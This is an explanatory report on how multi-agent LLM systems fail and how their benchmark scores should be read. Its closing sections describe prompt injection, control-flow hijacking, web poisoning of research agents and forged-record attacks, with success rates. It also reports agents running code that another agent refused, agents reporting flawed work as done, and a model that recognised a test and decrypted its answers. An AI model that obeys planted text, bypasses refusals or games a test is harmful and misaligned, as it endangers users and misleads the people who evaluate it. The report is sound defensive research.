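| Category | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Ignoring the task's instructions, repeating a step | 41.77% |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information, failing to ask for clarification | 36.94% |
| Verification | Stopping too early, approving a wrong result | 21.30% |

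Many of these failures could also happen to a single agent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents' runs and put 32.3% of failures in the category for misalignment between agents. The largest part of that, at 13.2%, was agents acting against their own stated reasoning, which a single agent can also do. Withheld information accounted for 0.8%, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. The category's size therefore probably overstates how often poor communication causes failures, although the proportions may differ in systems whose agents exchange more messages.

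Cemri's team tried clearer roles and better orchestration, and found these were not enough on their own. The team also argued that better models would not fix everything, because even a group of capable people can fail if it is badly organised. Results from Kim's study and from Yang and Shi are consistent with this, since capable models did badly in teams that divided the work poorly.

MAST fits less well when the agents belong to different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that come from private information, such as never discovering what another agent can do. It also describes an agent that delegates work and then doesn't use the result. The user's assistant could make either mistake with the airline's agent, even if each agent worked perfectly on its own.

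### From a missing date to a wrong answer

An honest mistake can spread among agents. Suppose an orchestrator has to answer GAIA's question about the acne trial that ran from January to May 2018.

1. The orchestrator tells a sub-agent to find the enrolment figure for the trial of *Helicobacter pylori* in acne patients. It leaves out the dates.
2. The sub-agent finds two trials that fit, opens the first and reports "120 patients enrolled", with a link. It doesn't mention the other trial.
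3. The orchestrator asks a second sub-agent to check that the linked record gives an enrolment of 120.
4. The second sub-agent opens the record, sees 120 and reports that the figure is correct.
5. The orchestrator answers "120", which is the figure for the wrong trial.

Every report in this example is true. The second sub-agent followed the orchestrator's instruction exactly, but it only checked whether the number matched the page, not whether the page answered the question. Adding three more checkers with the same instruction would raise the orchestrator's confidence without improving the answer. Giving one checker the user's original question would probably have exposed the mistake.

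Similar failures occur in real runs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier agents was substantive. In another case, agents criticised each other's forecasts until the one with the correct minority view abandoned it, which shows that discussion can remove the independence that makes a second opinion useful.

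### Finding the agent and the step responsible

It is hard to say which agent caused the wrong answer in the invented example, because the orchestrator left out the dates, the first sub-agent didn't mention the other trial, and the check was too narrow. Under MAST, these could count as a specification failure, withheld information and faulty verification. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lets annotators give one failure several labels for this reason.

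*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Its labels identify the one agent responsible for each failure and the step at which that agent made the decisive error. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. In the hand-built systems, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer could use them to decide which agent to improve first, but shouldn't rely on them to explain a particular failure.

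*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find errors in long trajectories, including some from GAIA. People annotated 148 trajectories using a detailed list of error types. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. A long trajectory can contain many errors, and it mixes the model's reasoning with tool output, so a reader has to work out which of the two went wrong.

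Newer models can probably do better than these 2025 figures, and researchers are still developing methods, such as *DCFA* (2026). Sorting failures into categories seems easier than locating them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the strongest of four automated judges agreed with people's category labels at a kappa of 0.76. It still recommends keeping a model's proposed explanation separate from one a person has approved, and recording the cause as unresolved when the evidence fits several explanations. It also advises developers to rule out a faulty grader or a broken test environment before blaming an agent.

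### When to add another agent

The evidence for adding agents is strongest when a task splits into independent parts and contains more material than one agent can read well, as when looking up the boards of dozens of companies. A single agent should be the default when each step depends on the last, as in PlanCraft. It should also be the default for conversations with customers, at least until a better-designed team does well on them.

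A team of agents needs a budget large enough for both the work and the messages between agents. With a tight limit, a team can use most of its budget on coordination and never finish, as happened on τ²-bench. Larger teams also use more tokens in total, even when each agent uses fewer. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which had agents build applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the team grew.

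A user in a hurry may still prefer a team that is no more accurate than a single agent, because parallel searches finish sooner. To improve accuracy, a developer should first give the extra tokens to a single agent, or use them on a better model, and add agents only if a team beats that result. These controlled comparisons used teams built from ordinary models and did not test models trained to direct sub-agents, such as Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6, which may waste fewer tokens on coordination.

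## How to read a score: noise, cost and repeatability

A developer choosing between two models, or between one agent and a team of agents, needs to know how large a difference in scores must be to be meaningful. A score of 93% depends on which questions the system answered, how many times its developers ran it and which run they reported. It doesn't reflect what the run cost or whether the system would get the same questions right again.

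### GAIA scores since 2023

The best published score on GAIA rose from 15% in 2023 to 93.36% in June 2026. The scores in between come from different sets of questions, so the table shows the overall trend more reliably than the size of any single change.

| Date | System | Questions | Score | What the score is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins | All 466 | 15% | Researchers' own test, run by hand |
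| October 2024 | omne v0.1 | 300 test questions | 40.5% | Leaderboard entry |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | Validation set | 67.36% | Developer's own figure |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4, HAL Generalist Agent scaffold | 165 validation questions | 64.85% | One run by outside testers |
| June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai Research Lab v22 | 300 test questions | 93.36% | Leaderboard entry |

The leading entry on GAIA's official leaderboard missed about 20 of the 300 test questions. It scored 97.85% on Level 1, 91.82% on Level 2 and 87.76% on Level 3. It combines four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which both date from August 2025. On the validation set, single runs scored at most 62.80% with GPT-5 and 28.48% with Opus 4.1, according to *GAIA Benchmark*. The gap could come from combining the models well, making many attempts or tuning the system to GAIA, and readers can't tell which from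 the leaderboard.

GAIA's leaderboard shows only the best run, while its paper reports averages over several runs where possible. GAIA's team has closed the validation set leaderboard because it was "no longer informative".

### Three sets of questions under one name

GPT-5 scored 62.80% on GAIA's 165 validation questions. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Agentic Search on GAIA text* listed it at 76.4% on a text-only version of the benchmark.

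Many papers on search agents use a text-only subset of 103 validation questions and leave out the other 62, so a system can do well without being able to process images or audio. In *ReThinker*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested their system on this subset and used GPT-4.1 to grade the answers. A score from such a paper can therefore be based on different questions and different grading from a leaderboard score.

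Scores on the validation and test sets aren't comparable, even though the two sets have almost the same mix of difficulty levels. The validation answers are public, so a model may have learned them in training, and developers can tune their prompts to those questions. The two sets may also have different shares of faulty answers, since anivenu audited only the validation set. A system that scores 80% on the validation set and later 90% on the test set may not have improved.

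### BrowseComp in 2026

Steel.dev, which compiles published results, ranked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra first on BrowseComp in October 2026. The best entry from December 2025 on the same list, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 77.9%.

| System | Reported | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Several agents | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | July 2026 | Four parallel agents | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | One agent, best result at any reasoning setting | 91.5% |
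| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Maximum reasoning, with a compacted history | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | One agent, up to 10 million tokens per question | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | One model | 90.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | One agent | 88.0% |

Mythos 5 with several agents has the highest score in the table, but Steel.dev ranks that model joint ninth, based on its single-agent score. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol separately as one model and as a team. The top rank therefore depends partly on how the list's editors treat teams.

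Changing the set-up can move a score by more than the gaps between the top scores in the table. Using several agents added 1.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.3 for Mythos 5. Qwen3.5-397B scored 78.6% with a scaffold that discarded old history and 69.0% with one that condensed it. AREX-2, a fine-tuned model with only 27 billion parameters, scored 84.0% when allowed up to 1,500 turns per question. That is slightly above the corrected single-agent score of Claude Opus 4.6.

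Most of these figures come from the developers. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, ran its own comparison of four models and four search providers in August 2026. Its best result was 89.0%, from Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and a limit of 25 search turns. The 95% interval was 86.2% to 91.3%, so the result is consistent with the 90.8% Anthropic reported.

Leaked answers may have raised some BrowseComp scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

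### The margin of error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the similar questions its makers could have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a system answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly in one run, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 80% on GAIA's 165 validation questions has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 165), or about ±6 points. For 93% on the 300 test questions, the margin is about ±3 points. For 80% on the 103 text-only questions, it is nearly ±8 points. The top ten systems on Wizwand's list score between 71.5% and 80.3%, and the gap between GPT-5 and first place is four questions.

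BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a score of 91% has a margin of error of only about 1.6 points. Even so, five of the single-agent and multi-agent results in the table lie between 90.4% and 92.2%, which is too close to rank them with much confidence.

Comparing two margins is a crude test when both systems answered the same questions. An easy question that both got right says nothing about which is better, so a tester can look only at the questions where they disagreed. If system B alone was right on *b* questions and system A alone on *a*, the margin for the difference between their scores is:

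margin = 1.96 × √(*a* + *b* − (*b* − *a*)² / *n*) / *n*

Suppose assistant A answers 132 of 165 questions correctly and assistant B answers 138, a difference of 3.6 points. If they disagree on ten questions, with B right on eight of them, the margin of error is 3.7 points and B is probably better. If they disagree on 50, with B right on 28, the margin of error is 8.4 points and the difference could easily be luck. Readers can make this comparison only when testers publish results for each question, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* does with its logs.

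These formulas account for chance variation in which questions the makers wrote and how a single run went. They don't account for a wrong answer key or leaked answers, which can bias every run's score in the same direction however many questions there are.

### Why the best run flatters a system

An agent can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next, because its model's output varies and the web returns different pages. Suppose an agent always solves 99 of the 165 validation questions, never solves 33, and solves each of the other 33 half of the time. Its true average is 70%, and the scores of individual runs have a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points.

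If the developers run the system ten times and publish the best result, they can expect a score of nearly 73% without cheating or improving the system. This bias grows with the number of runs and is larger for agents whose results vary more, so a leaderboard of best runs favours developers who can afford many runs.

When developers test many versions of a system and keep the one with the highest score, that version is probably better than average, but luck probably raised its score as well. Keeping the test answers private doesn't prevent this if developers can submit repeatedly and see each score. A developer can avoid most of this bias by using the validation set to choose a version, then reporting the average of several new runs on the test set.

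*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading a single run can be by giving GPT-5.4 nano a web search tool and 27 GAIA questions. In a single run it answered 17 correctly, or 63%, but repeated runs put its average at about 54%. Part of the gap may come from the settings, since the paper describes the single run as always choosing the model's most likely output, while the repeated runs allowed more variation. The size of the gap is also uncertain with so few questions. Still, only about six questions had a success rate above 90% in the repeated runs, so the agent clearly couldn't be counted on to repeat most of its 17 correct answers.

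Repeating every question many times is expensive, so Kher and colleagues proposed a method for choosing which question to run next. After each run, the method updates its estimate of every question's success rate, then picks the question whose next result should most reduce uncertainty about how many questions have a success rate above a chosen threshold (90% for GAIA). Questions the agent has failed every time soon get few further runs, but a question it has passed ten times out of ten may still need more, because its true success rate could be below 90%. On GAIA and a text-based household benchmark, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than repeating all questions equally often.

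### At least one success, or success every time

Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two very different ways. For a task that an agent solves with probability *p* on each independent attempt:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that they all do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.8, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 0.9997, while pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A developer could therefore report a score of nearly 100% or about 33% for the same agent on the same task, depending on the metric.

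Pass@5 is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a set of tests for a computer program. It is much less useful for the clinical-trial question, because a user who receives five answers with three different enrolment figures still doesn't know which is right. For work that an agent repeats without supervision, such as handling refund requests, pass^5 is more relevant.

An average score doesn't determine pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts at a task succeeds, or pass^5, the chance that all five do. One agent with an average of 80% might solve four-fifths of the tasks every time and the rest never, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80%. Another might have an 80% chance on every task, so its pass@5 is 99.97% and its pass^5 is 33%. The first agent is much easier to work with, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

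### What a score costs

Before 2025, it was hard to compare models fairly because almost every test used a different scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) introduced common testing software to fix this. HAL found that only two of its nine benchmarks had ever been run with the same scaffold for four or more of the models on its list.

HAL's software can run any agent that takes a task from a Python program and returns an answer. It runs tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours, and it records every model call and its price. The main experiment had 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the prices date from September 2025, so the rankings are out of date, though the lessons about method are less dated.

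HAL plotted accuracy against cost to show whether spending more improved accuracy. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no cheaper option is at least as accurate. These options include mixtures, such as sending 30% of tasks to one agent and the rest to another. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier per benchmark. The most expensive model was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven.

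The frontier for GAIA's validation questions, from *GAIA Benchmark*, has five entries, all using HAL Generalist Agent:

| Model and reasoning setting | Accuracy | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, high | 64.85% | $665.89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 64.24% | $122.49 |
| o4-mini, low | 58.18% | $73.26 |
| o4-mini, high | 54.55% | $59.39 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.36% | $4.97 |

Opus 4 got one more question right than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cost $543 more. A difference of one question is far too small to show that Opus 4 is more accurate, so anyone choosing between them in 2025 had little reason to pay more for Opus 4.

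Dollar costs are easy to understand but go out of date quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Counting tokens avoids this problem and can change how models compare. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for accuracy and token use on three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier for accuracy and dollar cost on only one of them.

The choice of scaffold affected both cost and accuracy. With the same high reasoning setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.24% on GAIA with one scaffold and 35.76% with the other, at nearly the same cost. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, nine times as much as GPT-5 with SeeAct, but their scores differed by only two points.

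Scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark usually beat the general scaffold, in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. But the general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons and is probably closer to what someone with varied tasks would use.

More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy than the lower one. Because those 21 cases include ties, the paper's summary overstates the result when it says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. Most comparisons also relied on single runs, and if reasoning had no effect, about half of them would have shown lower accuracy by chance. For the Claude models, the high setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result may not apply to newer models that reason for much longer.

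Costs also limit how often anyone can repeat a test. Five runs of Opus 4 on GAIA would have cost over $3,300. The team estimated that running Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, so it left that run out.

A run repeated months later may test a different model. HAL reports that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice. Services that resell access to models may also supply versions compressed to different degrees under one name. A careful report of a score therefore gives the date, provider, exact model version, scaffold and number of runs.

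### Ranking systems and ranking models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used HAL's data to work out which conclusions its scores can support. By then the data covered 29,923 runs, 54 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and 13 scaffolds. They rated each benchmark from 0 to 1 on how reliably it ranks the systems it tests, where 1 means that none of the variation in the ranking comes from luck or irrelevant conditions.

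Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold) and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models alone. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide for choosing a system to buy without reliably showing which company has the best model.

The reason lies in how the different sources of noise average out. For models, Hardy and colleagues use this formula:

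reliability = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₘₜ/*T* + *V*ₘₛ/*S* + *V*ᵣ/(*T* × *S*))

*V*ₘ is the variance from lasting differences between models. *V*ₘₜ comes from models suiting some tasks better than others, *V*ₘₛ from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and *V*ᵣ from everything else. *T* is the number of tasks and *S* the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks reduces all the noise except *V*ₘₛ/*S*.

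Suppose *V*ₘ and *V*ₘₛ are both 1, *V*ₘₜ is 2 and *V*ᵣ is 3.3. With 165 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is about 0.66. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, but two more scaffolds would raise it to 0.79. In the real data, unlimited tasks would add at most about 0.10 to the reliability of any benchmark. For Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

The team also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the models. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds; the 95% range for Online Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.577.

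A few tasks from each of many benchmarks rank models for general agent work better than many tasks from one. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The full set cost more than $47,000 to run, while about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71. These are projections from a statistical model, but the resulting ranking agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a simple average of scores did. The ranking is less helpful to someone who only needs an assistant to search the web, since most of the nine benchmarks test something else.

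A benchmark can rank systems reliably even when their scores are unreliable. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were considerably less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. This matters most when a company or regulator attaches a consequence to passing a fixed threshold.

### Measuring whether an agent is dependable

Even a well-measured average is little guide to how an agent behaves from one run to the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used GAIA's validation questions with a ReAct-style scaffold, and 26 τ-bench tasks that an earlier study had checked for errors.

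Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the models' randomness to zero where it could, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. It then changed the conditions in several ways:

- GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task with the same meaning.
- The software made tools fail at random, with a probability of 0.2.
- The team changed the names and formats that the tools used.
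- After finishing, each agent stated how confident it was in its result.

One of the study's main measures is outcome consistency. If an agent solves task *t* in a share *p̂*ₜ of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p̂*ₜ − 1)², and the team averages this over all tasks. Five successes or five failures in five runs give 1, four successes give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. With only five runs, scores tend to be somewhat too high. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0, because it would get some tasks mostly right or mostly wrong by luck.

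The team judged stated confidence mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent is 90% confident, the squared difference is 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails. The team subtracted the average from 1 so that higher scores are better.

Overall reliability is the average of three parts: consistency, which also covers the agent's actions and costs, predictability, which is the Brier-based score, and robustness to the changed conditions. The team kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action. *Benchmark*, the study's online dashboard for GAIA, lists results for all 15 agents, including these four:

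| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Brier-based score | Accuracy kept after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 88% |
| 68.5% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 77% |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 82% |
| 12.9% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 66% |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability on GAIA barely improved over two years of new models, while τ-bench showed moderate gains. An agent that answered 79.2% of GAIA's questions was hardly more reliable by this measure than one that answered 25.7%. Across all 15 agents there is some improvement, with the five most accurate averaging 0.83 for reliability and 72% for accuracy, compared with 0.75 and 26% for the five least accurate. The two scales aren't directly comparable because even poor agents score high on reliability. For example, the agent with 12.9% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.84, mainly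 because it fails the same questions every time.

The most accurate agent also has a consistency of 0.84. Combined with its accuracy of 79.2%, this implies that it would answer about 74% of the questions correctly twice in a row, and about 84% at least once in two attempts. If it had the same 79.2% chance of success on every question, those figures would be about 63% and 96%. Its successes are therefore fairly repeatable, but about one question in ten changes between right and wrong from one attempt to the next.

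Agents handled broken tools well but reworded questions much less well. The agent that scored 68.5% kept 99% of its accuracy when tools failed, but only 77% when GPT-4o reworded the questions, which would lower its score to about 53%. Some of that loss may come from flawed rewordings, since GAIA's questions are so exact that a small change of phrase could remove a detail the answer depends on. But this wouldn't explain why some agents lost almost no accuracy.

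Stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Newer models' confidence matched their average accuracy better than older models' did, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones. For the most accurate agent, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 57% of the time. That agent's Brier-based score was 0.80, but it would have scored about 0.84 if it had stated 79.2% confidence in every answer.

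The study used one scaffold per benchmark, and the same models might be more or less dependable with other scaffolds. It also set randomness to zero, which may have made some agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

### Would a good enough agent need a separate test?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability is just a by-product of capability. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can accurately report 100% confidence every time. On this view, measuring reliability separately would be wasted effort if models keep improving.

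The definition of outcome consistency supports part of this argument, because it implies that an agent with average accuracy *a* cannot have a consistency below (2*a* − 1)². At 79.2% accuracy, that minimum is only 0.34, so consistency can still vary widely. The minimum rises to 0.74 at 93% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

The team replies that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. Researchers also keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents are nearly perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. One may fail on the same tasks every time, so a developer can study those tasks and route them to a person, while another fails on different tasks each time.

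This reply is convincing for research questions and long tasks, but less so for routine work that agents have almost mastered, such as the office tasks on which the best agents score 98%. Even there, high accuracy guarantees that an agent is consistent, but not that it will warn the user when something goes wrong. Artificial Analysis found in the same office tests that agents usually reported flawed work as done.

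How much unpredictable failure matters depends on whether someone checks the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be useful to someone who reviews its work. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds or changed bookings with nobody checking.

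## Why agents believe false reports from one another

An orchestrator rarely sees what its sub-agents saw. Opening the source to check each report would defeat the purpose of delegating, so the orchestrator usually acts on the report without checking it.

Both honest mistakes and deliberate lies can spread this way. A liar who can edit a page or file that one of the system's agents will read can plant a false report without access to the system itself.

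### Findings and status information

A sub-agent's report can contain both content, such as an enrolment figure, and metadata, such as an error message or a suggested next step.

False status information can change what the system does, because the orchestrator uses status information to choose the next agent. For example, if a sub-agent wrongly reports that it can't read a trial registry in the normal way, the orchestrator may turn to an agent with different powers. False content usually leads to a wrong answer instead.

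Status information is also harder to check. An orchestrator can compare an enrolment figure with another source, but an error message describes a problem that only the sub-agent encountered. The orchestrator can't ignore such messages, because most are true and the team has to react to them to recover from real problems.

False content can still do a lot of damage. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested agents that search the web and write reports on topics such as investments and antivirus software. Adding as few as 13 words to one user-editable page, on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia, could influence many reports. The agents retrieved the planted text in 57% to 76% of runs on a topic and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. A reader could end up buying the wrong product even though the agents did nothing beyond writing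 the report the user asked for.

### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is text planted in content that an agent reads, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Control-flow hijacking is planted content that changes which agent or tool a multi-agent system runs next. Hijacking can work even if no agent would obey an instruction from a web page, because the planted text looks like ordinary status information. The sub-agent repeats the text in a report, and the orchestrator tries to solve the supposed problem it describes. By then, the attacker's request appears to come from a trusted agent.

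Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, a name from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. A confused deputy is a component with legitimate powers that is led to use them for someone else. Suppose a company's compiler has permission to change the billing file, but a user doesn't. If the user names the billing file as the place to save the compiler's output, the compiler uses its own permission to overwrite the bills.

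In a multi-agent system, a browsing agent may send reports to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator may order another agent to run a program. Someone who writes a web page may be able to get the agents to do both, even though the page itself can do neither.

### How often a web page took control in 2025

Triedman and colleagues measured how often this works. They assumed that every agent was honest and that the attacker could not send the system messages, but controlled something it might read, such as a web page or an email attachment. The victim was the user, who had asked for something harmless. The attacker wanted to run a program on the user's computer or obtain the user's private data.

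The team tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, and changed their default settings as little as possible. They ran each variant of the attack ten times and counted a run as successful if the system reached the point of running the harmful program. The table shows the success rates for attacks that began with a malicious web page.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Published average |
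|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% |

The paper reports averages across models of 45% to 64% for these results, which are probably too low. The individual models' rates average 67%, 70% and 77% for the three AutoGen systems. The published averages match the results of a separate test in which the malicious content was in a file on the user's computer, so the paper seems to have swapped the two sets of figures.

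Older forms of prompt injection succeeded against the same systems only 0% or 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran the harmful program when a user asked for it directly. Yet systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the trials with a web page, so the model's behaviour in direct conversation poorly predicted the safety of the whole system.

Success depended heavily on the details of the attack. MetaGPT ran the program in 45% of trials that used a web page but only 3% of those that used a local file. Stealing the user's data took more steps and worked less often. This attack was tested only on CrewAI, where it succeeded in 3% to 27% of trials that began with a web page.

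These rates apply to default settings and to models available in early 2025. They show that the designs had no reliable built-in protection, but not how often an attack would succeed against a system that someone had tried to secure.

### Why a refusal did not stop the system

Some agents in these experiments recognised the danger, but the attack still succeeded. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program. The agent that reads files then wrote one, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings next to the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code.

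An orchestrator can treat an agent's refusal like any other failed step. Its job is then to find another way to finish the task, which may mean asking another agent. A refusal protects the whole system only if the orchestrator takes it as a reason to stop.

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) measured how often refusals fail when GPT-4o agents receive harmful requests directly from the user. On a set of dangerous programming tasks, refusals or warnings from Magentic-One's sub-agents stopped the system in 9.0% of runs. In another 4.7%, the system carried on despite them, so about a third of these objections had no effect. On the other sets of tasks, the system rarely ignored a sub-agent's objection.

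More often, no agent objected, as in 66% of Magentic-One's runs on a set of harmful web tasks. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the Orchestrator's small instructions. An agent told only to "click the button" can't tell that the click will publish something harmful. However, a single agent completed more of these tasks than Magentic-One did (46% against 34%), so dividing the work didn't make every kind of attack easier.

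### Newer models and forged records

Models from 2026 are better at resisting planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts worked, ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. An attacker who can try repeatedly could still get through, and the competition did not test teams of agents.

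*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) is the closest thing to a retest on teams. It used Claude Code and Codex, both of which can create sub-agents. Each system had to answer 180 questions about invented facts by searching a collection of files in which the researchers had planted forged records. Most forgeries had an impossible date and a missing catalogue entry, which a careful reader could notice.

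The table shows how many of the 180 answers were wrong because of the forgery. Claude Code used Claude Opus 5 as the orchestrator and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the weaker sub-agent, while Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra.

| System and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker model reads them alone | Orchestrator relies on weaker sub-agent | Orchestrator relies on equally strong sub-agent |
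|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five forged documents | 99 | Not tested | 122 | Not tested |
| Claude Code, false correction without the two signs | 175 | Not tested | 173 | Not tested |

In the first three rows, using a cheaper sub-agent removed most of the protection that a strong orchestrator would have provided. Equally strong sub-agents made almost no errors, so delegation alone did not cause this. The last two rows limit the finding, because strong models often believed forgeries too. When the two signs were missing, Claude Code did equally badly with and without a sub-agent.

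Reports from Claude Code's sub-agents show part of what went wrong. When Opus 5 read the five forged documents itself, it noted the missing catalogue entry every time, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 cases. The system gave the wrong answer in 22% of cases where the report mentioned the missing entry and 64% of cases where it didn't. This suggests that the omission mattered, but the same comparison showed no clear effect for the false expert note. Even when the report mentioned the missing entry, the orchestrator did much worse than when it read the files itself.

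The experiment made checking unusually hard. In normal use, Claude Code's orchestrator could look at the original, but here it had no tools for reading files when it delegated. The attack did not work in a code repository, where a quick search was enough to check a claim.

Wang and Mannby also tested a chain in which an attacker misled one agent, which then reported to another. The second agent repeated the mistake in 751 of 757 cases, even when it was a strong model such as GPT-5.5. It had little chance of catching the mistake because it had no other evidence. Still, the result shows that a strong model at the end of a chain can't correct a false report by reasoning alone.

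These tests used false content. Explicit instructions planted in the files failed wherever the researchers tried them. The researchers did not test false status information designed to make the orchestrator run a program, so the results don't show how far the success rates from 2025 have fallen.

### Requests that come from another agent

An agent may also do something for another agent that it would refuse to do for a person. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to get 18 models to install malicious software. Seventeen models complied at least once when a user made the request, 15 when the request was hidden in a document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on.

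These figures are weak evidence of how often such attacks work, because a model counted as vulnerable if one of up to 18 attempts succeeded. Only three models complied with another agent after refusing a user or ignoring a document. The receiving agent's only job was also to carry out what the other agent sent, so it may have been following its role rather than trusting a peer more than a user.

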